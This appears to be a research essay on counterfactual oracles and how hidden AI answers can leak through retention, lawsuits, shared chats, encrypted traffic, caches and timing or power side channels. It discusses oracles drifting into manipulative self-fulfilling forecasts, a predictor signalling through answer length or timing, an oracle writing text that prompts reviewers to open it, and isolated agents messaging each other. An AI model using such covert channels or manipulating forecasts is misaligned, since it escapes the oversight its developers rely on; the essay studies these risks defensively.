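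The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse practice answers as examples for the model to copy, which makes the model more likely to use the same words again. A search of GPT-5.5's example data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

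OpenAI did not separate the effect of reusing answers from the direct effect of the reward, but the case shows that scores on practice answers can change what users read months later. In the company experiment, a measurement that doesn't depend on the oracle's forecast pulls the forecast for company 20 back to 6, whereas no outside measurement fixed the right number of goblins.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why selection matters more than reuse. Suppose human writers use a word in 1% of answers, each model gets half its examples from the previous model and half from human writers, and every model copies the mix it learns from. If developers pick the old model's answers without regard to the word, its share stays at 1%. If they are 1.5 times as likely to pick an answer with the word, the share settles at about 2%. If they are 2.5 times as likely, each generation multiplies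 a small share by about 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 and adds the human writers' contribution, so the share climbs to about 19%.

AI text can also change which author a model predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* includes an essay on the future of AI that GPT-3.5 wrote and attributed to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because the model's extra training may have biased it toward describing itself as an AI, and a later attempt to repeat the result produced different text. The concern is that a model asked for unusually good work may infer that the author is an AI, and then imitate a dangerous AI.

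Developers could try to remove all AI text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. But the model can't learn this from the data if some AI text remains. A capable AI might also persuade people to write text that serves its goals. Keeping a predictor's own hidden answers out is easier, because its developers know where those answers are stored.

Bengio and colleagues would label such text instead of removing it. Their dataset distinguishes facts, such as direct measurements, from records of what somebody claimed. An old forecast of 10 would enter the dataset as "the predictor forecast a profit of 10", which remains true even if the company earned 6.

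### Oracles that learn from one another

Another problem arises when several groups build counterfactual oracles for the same market. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if each oracle has its own random draw, one oracle's answer may be hidden while people are reading another's. The oracles then learn from outcomes that the others have influenced, and the commenter expected them to end up making manipulative predictions. Dai agreed only vaguely and asked for a specific example, and got a sketch of rival groups predicting the stock market in reply.

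The company model can illustrate this with two identical oracles, each of which rarely has its answer hidden. The company's profit is 10 if no one reads a forecast, and both oracles start with the honest forecast of 10. While the first oracle's answer is hidden, people read the second's forecast of 10, and the profit becomes 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 13. The first oracle learns to forecast 13. When the second's answer is hidden, people read the first's forecast of 13, the profit becomes 7 + 0.6 × 13 = 14.8, and the second learns to forecast 14.8.

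The forecasts keep rising until they come true. If h is the chance that an oracle's answer is hidden, they settle at

y = 10 × (1 − 0.3(1 − h))/(1 − 0.6(1 − h)).

This gives about 12.1 if each oracle hides half its answers, 15.9 if it hides one in ten and 17.3 if it hides one in a hundred. A single predictor scored on published forecasts would settle at 17.5. Rare erasure therefore removes almost all of the protection when there are two oracles, although the frequency of erasure made no difference to the best answer when there was one.

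But neither oracle can affect its own score. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, changing it doesn't affect that day's profit, so the condition E(F | E, y) = E(F | E) holds for each oracle separately. The commenter was right that the forecasts become self-fulfilling, but the scores don't reward either oracle for manipulation. Still, if several forecasts could come true, as with the bank run, the pair might settle on a harmful one because of where they started.

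The incentive to give self-fulfilling answers can return if oracles can predict how similar their outputs will be. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers an AI that predicts another system will give nearly the same output as its own. The AI may then treat the two outputs as correlated and choose an answer that would come true if both systems gave it.

One remedy, hinted at in the comment, is for all the oracles to use the same random draw in the same way. People then see either every answer or none, and in this example both forecasts return to 10. But rival companies would have to cooperate. The alternative is to score only episodes in which every answer happens to be hidden. With five independent oracles that each hide one answer in ten, this happens in one episode in 100,000.

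A shared draw also does not address machines that exchange information directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents could run commands, which predictors cannot, so the finding is evidence about how isolation fails but not about how oracles behave.

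### Predictors that work out a hidden answer

*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that even if an answer stays hidden, another AI system may predict it and people may act on that prediction. How much this matters depends on how the system that produced the answer learns. Gradient descent treats the measured profit as a fixed number, so it doesn't push the weights toward answers that would be useful if someone else predicted them. A method that compares whole versions of a system could favor such answers, because a version whose typical answers are easy to predict, and come true once others act on them, would score better than its rivals. The paper also raises the possibility that a model might reason about these effects by itself, even if training never rewarded it for doing so, but reports no experiment on how likely that is.

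Asking the model to imagine that nobody reads its answer doesn't help, because the imagined world still contains the other predictors. The paper instead proposes asking about a world without powerful AI systems. The prompt then has to explain their absence, for example with a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a long slump in AI research or a nuclear war. The event has to slow AI down without being too unlikely, but it doesn't have to be something anyone wants.

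The difficulty is that people can give the model only observations, such as news reports of the disaster, and a powerful AI could have faked them. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to such an AI already existing, and assumes that it would fake exactly these reports. If the real disaster has a probability of 0.1%, then after seeing the reports the model should believe in the fake with probability

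0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

The prompt has made the model more confident that a powerful AI exists. For a disaster with a 10% probability, the figure is about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the paper also concludes that, in general, an observation less likely than the existence of a deceptive AI should usually lead the model to predict that AI's output.

A safer variant is to ask only about the past, which today's answers can't influence. That rules out forecasts, and if developers also train only on old data, the model has less information. Even then, the model might reason from its own existence and assume a past that leads to its creation.

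The remedy also makes the answer describe a world without AI. The paper's main proposed use for predictive models is to obtain research, and a proof or an experimental design from that world might be just as good in this one. But a profit forecast might not be useful here. A company that sells chips to AI developers might go bankrupt in the imagined world, and a correct prediction of that would do little to help its managers plan for next year.

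## How likely is it that someone reads a stored answer later?

The chance that someone reads a stored answer later depends first on how long copies of it last. A forecast from a commercial AI service usually exists in at least two places. The developer that runs the model has a copy for as long as its policy allows, and the customer may have another, which they can keep indefinitely.

### How long developers keep answers

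OpenAI and Anthropic keep a personal user's chats until the user deletes them, then remove them from their systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Retention periods vary more in other cases. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) includes the rules for its API, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers its most capable models. The periods below for Google's Gemini app come from a notice by Google (2025) and from ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms.

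| Situation | How long the developer keeps the answer |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI API with a zero-retention contract | Not at all |
| Gemini app with activity history switched off | Up to 72 hours |
| OpenAI API logs | 30 days |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for customers who otherwise have zero retention | 30 days, unless Anthropic exempts the customer |
| Gemini app, default setting | 18 months |
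| Claude chat that a safety system flags | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety score |
| Gemini chat that a human reviewer has examined | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |
| Claude chat that the user lets Anthropic train on | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| ChatGPT or Claude chat that nobody deletes | No fixed limit |

A zero-retention contract stops only the developer from keeping a copy of the answer. If a customer's script saves the nightly profit forecast in a spreadsheet, the forecast lasts as long as the spreadsheet. A counterfactual oracle's answer must also be stored, at least until the grader has finished.

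Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026. The company says it adopted the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as a safety flag. A log they cannot alter records each access.

Employers may also be able to read stored answers. Under terms that OpenAI changed in May 2026, administrators of a business workspace can view and export their colleagues' conversations, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*. The same change lets OpenAI keep deleted or unsaved conversations for more than 30 days if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Google lets business administrators keep conversations indefinitely or have them deleted automatically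 after a set period, such as 3 months, 18 months or 3 years.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make an exception to deletion when the law requires them to keep data. In 2025, this exception suspended deletion for most of OpenAI's customers.

### Stored chats in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. In January 2025 the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to make it preserve all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI did not say in its later replies whether it would do so without an order.

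On May 13, 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the ordinary API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero retention.

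OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. According to Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, the order that lifted this duty left the logs already saved accessible and still required OpenAI to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged. In October 2025, OpenAI still held some user data from April to September of that year. It said that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and that it would not hand the data to the Times or the court "at this time".

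A forecast made through the ordinary API in June 2025 may have stayed in storage for months or years past its 30-day limit. No public report shows that an outsider has read any of the deleted chats. The order removed a protection people had relied on, and neither the user nor the developer could prevent this.

A second dispute did give outsiders access to stored chats. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which gives the company's side of the case. The parties later fought over 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. This sample left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so it contained no nightly forecasts of the kind described here.

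OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. OpenAI complied with the decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million logs instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits what the parties may do with the material.

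Two months later Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". A retention policy is therefore an imperfect guide to what a company holds, since the company may not have a complete list.

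In July 2026 the newspapers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. OpenAI called the accusation "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August OpenAI opposed sanctions that could stop it from using the 20-million-chat sample in its own defense (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). At the start of November the court had still not ruled on the central question of whether copyright law permits the training (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

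An ordinary chat seems unlikely to be read, judging by these numbers. If OpenAI had at least ten billion logs, a random sample of 20 million included at most one in 500 of them. A person who opened one chat a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 167 years to open the whole sample, so most of it has almost certainly never been opened. If lawyers opened 100,000 chats, which is only a guess, they read at most one in 100,000 of the logs.

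### Shared chats that turned up in search engines

Search engines have exposed stored chats to far more people than the lawsuit has. When a user presses "share" in a chatbot, the service creates a web page with a copy of the conversation. Most users mean to send the link to a friend or colleague, but in several cases search engines found the pages.

Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions and at least one password. xAI, which makes Grok, had published the links automatically without warning users. Two users didn't know their chats were public until a reporter contacted them.

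ChatGPT warned its users and required them to opt in before a shared chat could appear in search results. Google still indexed thousands of chats, some highly personal, and OpenAI withdrew the option soon after the press noticed. Nolan put the number at over 4,500. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher then collected more than twenty times as many, including what appeared to be confidential contracts.

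Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found that nearly 50,000 ChatGPT conversations had been removed from Google's index, but 110,000 were still in the Wayback Machine, the nonprofit Internet Archive's public archive of old web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported a total of more than 130,000 conversations on the Internet Archive when other chatbots were included.

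It happened again with Claude in July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum discovered a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared conversations, some with home addresses or the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The phrase soon stopped working, but Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, found that many of the pages still opened for anyone with the link. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats, and that people who share a conversation make it public.

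None of this measures how likely an oracle's hidden answer is to leak. Someone had to press "share" for each of these chats, and nobody would do that with an answer no one has seen. The users had also normally read the conversations already, so the incidents only show how a record gains more readers after its first. They are better evidence that, after a leak, copies spread to places the developer doesn't control and the first public count can be far too low.

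### From one year to thirty

A small yearly chance of a reading adds up if the answer stays in storage. If the chance is r each year, the chance that someone reads the answer within n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 1% and n = 30, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. The 1% is an illustration, and the court case suggests it is much too high for an ordinary chat. Deletion lowers the chance by shortening the period. At the same yearly rate, an answer deleted after 30 days has a 0.08% chance of being read.

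The formula assumes that every year is equally risky, which is unrealistic. Review by safety staff and engineers probably happens mostly in the first weeks. After that an answer may sit untouched for years until a lawsuit, a crime or a bankruptcy makes people search the archive. Suppose the chance is 0.1% in 29 of the 30 years and 20% in the one year with a lawsuit. The total is then

1 − 0.999²⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 22%,

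and nearly all of it comes from the lawsuit. Someone who measured the rate in a quiet year and extrapolated would get about 3%.

A lawsuit can also open a whole archive at once. Suppose 1,000 stored answers each have a 1% chance of being read this year. If the chances are independent, people will read about ten and will almost certainly read at least one. If the answers can only be read through a single lawsuit that exposes them all, there is a 99% chance that nobody reads any and a 1% chance that people read all 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but the second is worse if the answers do more damage together, like the two halves of a ten-bit message that Armstrong and O'Rorke warn about.

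One disclosure can make another more likely. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with an 18-year-old who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. OpenAI had tried to keep the conversations sealed. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge considered a blanket seal particularly inappropriate because media coverage had already made many of the messages public.

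Cheap AI search probably also raises the chance that someone reads an answer in an old archive. If a person takes a minute to read a chat and costs $30 an hour, reading 20 million chats costs $10 million. If an AI system can check each chat for a hundredth of a cent, checking them all costs $2,000, and a person then reads only the few it selects. Both prices are assumptions. But if an answer is stored for 30 years, its chance of being read also depends on future search prices, which could be far lower than today's.

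Companies' ability to search their own logs is already a legal issue. The Los Angeles Times reports that a lawyer for the newspapers accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting, for two years, its ability to find copyrighted text in its logs and training data. OpenAI denies the newspapers' allegations and says the limits on sharing its logs protect users' privacy.

### Which answers people find

The random sample in the Times case is unusual. People normally open a stored answer because something about it, or about the person who asked, caught their attention.

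In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user's crime led people to the chats. ChatGPT's responses also mattered because the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence. The judge called those responses a central issue, including the alleged answers to requests for violent sexualized fantasies. The ruling allows only narrow redactions, such as advice on making explosives and other weapons, so the public will see most of the conversations.

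Retention rules similarly affect which answers survive. Under the 30-day rule for its most capable models, Anthropic deletes ordinary answers after a month but can keep flagged ones longer. For business products in general, it keeps flagged text for up to two years. Year-old records from such a service would therefore contain mainly text that a safety system had flagged as suspicious, plus anything under a legal hold.

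Later events can lead someone to read a stored forecast. If company 20 goes bankrupt, its investors' lawyers may ask for every stored forecast of its profits. A forecast of 6 probably wouldn't interest them much, but an unopened forecast of bankruptcy would, because they could argue that the managers had a warning and ignored it. If the company had done well, the same file might have stayed unread.

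Averages are misleading here because the harmful answers are also the ones that people look for. Suppose one stored answer in a hundred is alarming and people are 100 times as likely to read an alarming answer as an ordinary one. About half the answers that people read are then alarming. If reading an alarming answer causes 50 units of harm and reading an ordinary one causes 1 unit, multiplying the average chance of a reading by the average harm across all stored answers gives an estimate about 17 times too low.

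The selection may work differently for an oracle that answers only with numbers. A classifier for weapons advice is unlikely to flag a profit of 6, although an engineer might still notice an unusual number. Long written answers contain much more that people and machines can search for.

### Before and after the score

A predictor whose only goal is a high current score can gain from a reading only if it happens before the grader scores the answer. The grader scores the company forecast after one year, using that year's profit. If the forecast stays in storage for 30 years with a constant 1% yearly chance of being read, the total chance of a reading is about 26%, but only 1 percentage point of that falls in the first year. The other 25 points give such a predictor no reason to steer, because those readings would happen after scoring.

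Someone is more likely to read an answer before it is scored if the question is about the distant future. The table gives the chance of this for three illustrative yearly rates.

| Time until scoring | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 26% | 96% |

These figures can stand in for the leak probability L in the earlier examples. The oracle that could add an escape message for a small penalty came out ahead on average once L passed about 9%. L reaches that level if scoring is about nine and a half years away at 1% a year, or about eleven months away at 10%. The bank-run forecast switches when L reaches one third, which takes about 40 years at 1% a year and nearly four years at 10%.

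The table somewhat overstates the danger for forecasts of profits and bank runs, since a manager who finds a forecast on the last day of the year can do little to change that year's profit. It also assumes that the rate at which people read stored answers doesn't depend on what the answers say, which is wrong if an oracle can get itself flagged or write something that a lawyer's search will find.

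The simplest precaution is to ask questions whose outcomes will be known soon. Early scoring leaves less time for a leak and lets the oracle learn faster. Developers can then delete the answer as soon as the grader has scored it, which prevents most later readings. But a preservation order like the one from May 2025 could block that deletion, and developers can't rule one out in advance.

An answer read after scoring can still affect people. A rival could learn a company's plans from an old forecast, or a court could use it as evidence. Reading it can also change the outcomes of other questions that are still open. If managers find last year's forecast for company 20 and cut their spending, this year's profit changes. This year's hidden forecast did not cause that change, so the change gives the oracle no reason to distort the forecast. But the profit is no longer what it would have been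 if every answer had stayed unread.

Developers could also use an access log like Anthropic's to discard any episode in which someone opens the file before scoring. This can backfire if the reward is negative squared error, because an unscored episode then earns the highest possible reward. When its error is likely to be large, an oracle would do best to write something that makes a reviewer open the file. Penalizing the oracle for being read would instead lead it to avoid alarming answers, even true ones.

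Discarding episodes works if every answer is equally likely to be read, because discarding then has the same effect as making erasure events rarer. To come close to this condition, developers would have to keep hidden answers out of content-based safety reviews until the grader has finished, which would make them slower to notice a dangerous answer.

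## What do the time, energy and network traffic of an answer give away?

A computer has to do work to produce an answer, and other people may notice that work even if nobody opens the file. Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since at least 1973, when Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner.

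A program can leak data even if its messages and files are blocked. It could encode the data in the size of its bill. It could also switch between heavy calculation and disk access, and another program on the same computer could detect the pattern from changes in the computer's performance. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, any nonzero effect on the computer, however small, would be enough to send such a message reliably.

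Security researchers now usually call an unintended leak of this kind a side channel, as when a competitor notices that a predictor takes longer over hard questions. They call a deliberate signal a covert channel, as when the predictor makes an answer longer to signal to someone. Either can break the condition E(F | E, y) = E(F | E) if someone acts on it before the outcome is known.

### Why different answers leave different traces

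A language model repeats its calculation for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a 2,000-token answer takes roughly four times as long as a 500-token one. Many services stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words, but anyone who can watch the connection can still see the size and timing of each packet of data.

Speculative decoding adds more variation in timing and packet size. A small model or a simple rule drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. The main model accepts more of the draft in predictable passages, so those passages arrive faster and in larger packets.

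When a service caches its calculations for one prompt and reuses them for a later prompt that starts the same way, the first word of the later reply arrives sooner. The time saved depends on the prompt and not on the new answer, so it can expose an earlier answer only if that answer has become part of a prompt, as happens in a continuing chat.

Length is probably the easiest of these traces for a predictor to control. If it can write anything from 1 to 1,000 tokens, its choice of length can carry up to log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits to someone who can count the tokens. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found that the internal activity of language models contains an estimate of how much text remains. They could lengthen or shorten one model's answers by shifting that activity. The experiment shows that models have some of the information they would need to control their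 length, but it did not test whether any model uses length as a signal.

### Reading encrypted traffic

In one of the largest tests of streamed answers, *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. The score measures how well a classifier finds those conversations without raising false alarms, and 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

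McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier would find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The data can't establish that projection, and they themselves advise a conservative reading. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, a classifier that found 20% of the targets would raise about 13 false alarms for every target it found, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

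They tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini:

- Adding random text to each packet lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%.
- Mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. This defence typically doubles or triples the traffic.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after the researchers warned them. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues are less optimistic in *NetEcho* (2025). They examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. On medical and legal applications, their system recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. This was easier because the attacker could use the same application beforehand to collect examples of conversations with their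 traffic.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times. From the encrypted traffic, a classifier identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. It identified the model 97.7% of the time. This larger benchmark also made the observer's task easier, because the classifier chose only from categories or models it had already trained on and was given the start and end of each conversation.

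In these studies, traffic revealed a conversation's topic, much of its text or the model that wrote it. A counterfactual oracle that answers with a single number gives an observer much less information. It can gain from a leak only if the observer can distinguish different answers to the same question, such as profits of 6 and 10. The second forecast is one digit longer than the first, and a program that writes them as 06 and 10 removes that difference.

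Traffic also gives something away only if someone can receive it. A forecast from a commercial AI service crosses the internet to reach the customer, so an internet provider could record the packets. An oracle's hidden answer can create no traffic if it stays on the machine that scores it.

### Shared caches

Caching has exposed people's prompts to other customers. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 by comparing response times for new prompts and for prompts that another user had just sent. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the findings to them.

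By late 2025, sending requests directly to a provider looked safer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. But customers did share caches when they went through OpenRouter, a gateway that sends many people's requests to a provider under its own account. In tests between two different OpenRouter customers, Groq reported cached text every time and OpenAI did in 4.8% of tests. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts.

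A cache hit shows that somebody recently sent a prompt with a particular opening. For a predictor, this is an existence effect, because the prompt was the same whatever the predictor answered. A rival could learn that a company had asked about its profits, but not what the forecast was.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, propose sharing one cache across accounts but holding back the first token until it would have been ready without the cache. In one test this kept 98% of the throughput of an unprotected cache, while separate caches for each account kept 95%. Their system also calculates the bill as if the cache had not helped. Some providers discount cached text by 90%, so the leak could otherwise return through the bill, the route Lampson described.

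### When the answer stays on one machine

Without network traffic, an answer normally exposes only its running time, its power use and the delays it causes to other jobs. On a large commercial service, these delays seem very hard to detect. Sun and Xiao sent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini a prompt of either about 100,000 tokens or more, or 64 tokens, and timed other short requests sent around the same moment. From the timing of one such request, an observer could correctly guess which prompt had been sent at most about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a burst of 20 requests, the limit was looser, up to 57%, and the measured differences were still within the noise. The test covers the delays caused by reading a long prompt, but not those caused by writing a long answer.

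Sharing a single server is riskier. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a language model on one graphics processor (GPU) and a spying program on another in the same server, with both processors using the same main memory. The spying program timed only its own memory reads, which slowed down while the model was writing. The answer lengths estimated from these timings had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths when the researchers set the length of each answer, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop.

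The spying program could also sometimes detect whether the model had refused a request, because some models write much shorter refusals than answers. If a predictor sometimes writes "no prediction", a similar leak would be a content effect.

The method failed on about a third of runs because the program couldn't separate one answer from the next, and it detected nothing on a production setup that moved data in short bursts. Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. But Song and colleagues also used the same hardware as a covert channel, with two cooperating programs that exchanged 20 bits a second almost without error, fast enough to send a ten-bit message in half a second. A predictor that only writes text would have much less control over the memory than their sending program.

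A probe close to the hardware can pick up more than timing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the electromagnetic signals from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a language model. Their classifier identified which of 50 sensitive words the model was writing with 97.2% accuracy. They had trained it on those same words, fixed the processor's speed and placed the probe directly beneath the chip. This is a reason to restrict physical access to the hardware, but it hardly changes the risk from a remote attacker.

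### Energy, cost and displaced jobs

An answer uses electricity mainly when it is generated, so an unread answer takes as much energy to produce as the same answer would if someone read it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips account for 58% of this, and the rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, machines on standby, and overheads such as cooling. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* reports a complaint that Google's accompanying estimate of water use leaves out the water that power plants consume.

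Multiplying the median energy per request by the number of requests underestimates the total, because a few requests use far more energy than the rest. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a mixture of tasks and got a median of about 0.3 Wh but a mean of about 0.8 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used about 60% of the electricity. By these figures, requests in that tenth average about 4.8 Wh, over 13 times the average for the others.

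A nightly forecast that takes 0.8 watt-hours uses about 0.3 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run a one-kilowatt air conditioner for 18 minutes. Large deployments use far more. The Finnish trade press article *Paljonko ChatGPT-kysely kuluttaa?*, published by ETN, cites an estimate of 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day. If those queries also averaged 0.8 watt-hours, they would use 2 gigawatt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant draw of about 83 megawatts. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI as a whole used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025.

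The energy used depends partly on what the answer says, because energy per query grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens written (*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). Measurements on home computers in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) range from 98.6 joules per prompt (0.03 Wh) for one small model to 3,590 joules (1 Wh) for another that reasons at length before replying. A meter on the computer could easily show a difference of that size.

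Generating the answer also takes up a machine that might have done something else. If the machine would have been idle, nobody has to wait. If 50 jobs are queuing and a forecast goes ahead of them for 10 seconds, each job finishes 10 seconds later, a total delay of 500 seconds. A large service can spread this delay so thinly that no single customer could measure it, as in Sun and Xiao's tests, but the total may still be above zero. If demand stays high, the provider may buy more chips, which adds to customers' bills.

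At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one 0.8 Wh forecast costs less than a hundredth of a cent. A million unread answers a day would cost $80 a day in electricity, not counting the chips.

### Making every answer look the same

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what a program's bill and use of shared resources would look like. The operating system would then enforce the decision, for example by slowing the program down or adding fake disk reads. A less resource-intensive option was to accept some leakage but limit how much information could get out, which is the quantity C in the information bound described earlier.

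Modern defences apply the same idea to different traces.

| Remedy | Difference it hides | Main cost | What an observer may still see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-length output | The length of the answer, and any effect of length on the bill | Filler text, and a limit on long answers | Time spent reasoning before the answer |
| Constant running time | How long the calculation took | Every answer takes as long as the slowest one allowed | Changes in power use, unless the machine does dummy work |
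| Padding to a fixed packet size | The size of each packet | More data to send | The number and timing of packets |
| Batching | The size and timing of individual tokens | Readers wait longer for the first words | The total size, and when each batch arrives |
| Release on a schedule | When the answer was ready | A delay until the scheduled time | The size of the answer, power use and delays to other jobs |

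Strong protection can greatly increase a chatbot's network traffic. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested defences against an observer who uses speculative decoding to work out which of 50 medical questions a person asked. Batching reduced the observer's accuracy by up to 50%. Random padding reduced it by 70% but made packets up to 8.7 times as large. Padding every packet to the same size reduced it by 98% but made packets 230 times as large.

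Delaying replies involves a similar trade-off. *Mirage* (2026), a defence for shared caches, holds back fast replies until they are as slow as the slowest few percent of uncached ones, because methods with less overhead left detectable differences. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) argues that uniform delays penalise ordinary users.

Most of these drawbacks arise because people want to see a chatbot's words immediately. Nobody is waiting for a hidden forecast, so a company can pad it to 1,000 characters, send it in one piece and hold it until midnight with almost no downside. Hidden answers should therefore be much easier to protect than chats.

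Fixed times are also safer than random delays, because random noise averages out. In the earlier example, where random delays mostly hid a 1-millisecond difference in running time, a single observation could change the probability of any event by at most 4 percentage points. If the predictor repeats the same choice 100 times and someone averages the observed times, that maximum rises to 38 points. If every answer comes out at midnight, averaging the release times reveals nothing about the running time.

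If an answer that exceeds the time limit produces a visible error message, a predictor can send one bit by finishing on time or late. The program should therefore release something that looks the same from outside whether or not the answer was late, and record any timeout where only the grader can read it.

Hiding differences in power use takes more energy, because the machine has to keep working after a short answer is finished. Suppose answers average 500 tokens and the limit is 2,000. If the machine always does 2,000 tokens' worth of work, it uses about four times as much energy. It could run other customers' jobs in the spare time instead, but those jobs would finish sooner when the answer was short, so their timing would still reveal differences in answer length.

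None of the remedies in the table can remove the existence effect, because each one changes how an answer looks from outside after a machine has done the work of producing it. Dummy work removes a content effect by making the existence effect larger. For example, a company could hide which nights it asks for a forecast by running the predictor every night, with a made-up question when it has no real one. Outsiders could then learn nothing from the timing, but the company would pay for electricity and computer time every night.

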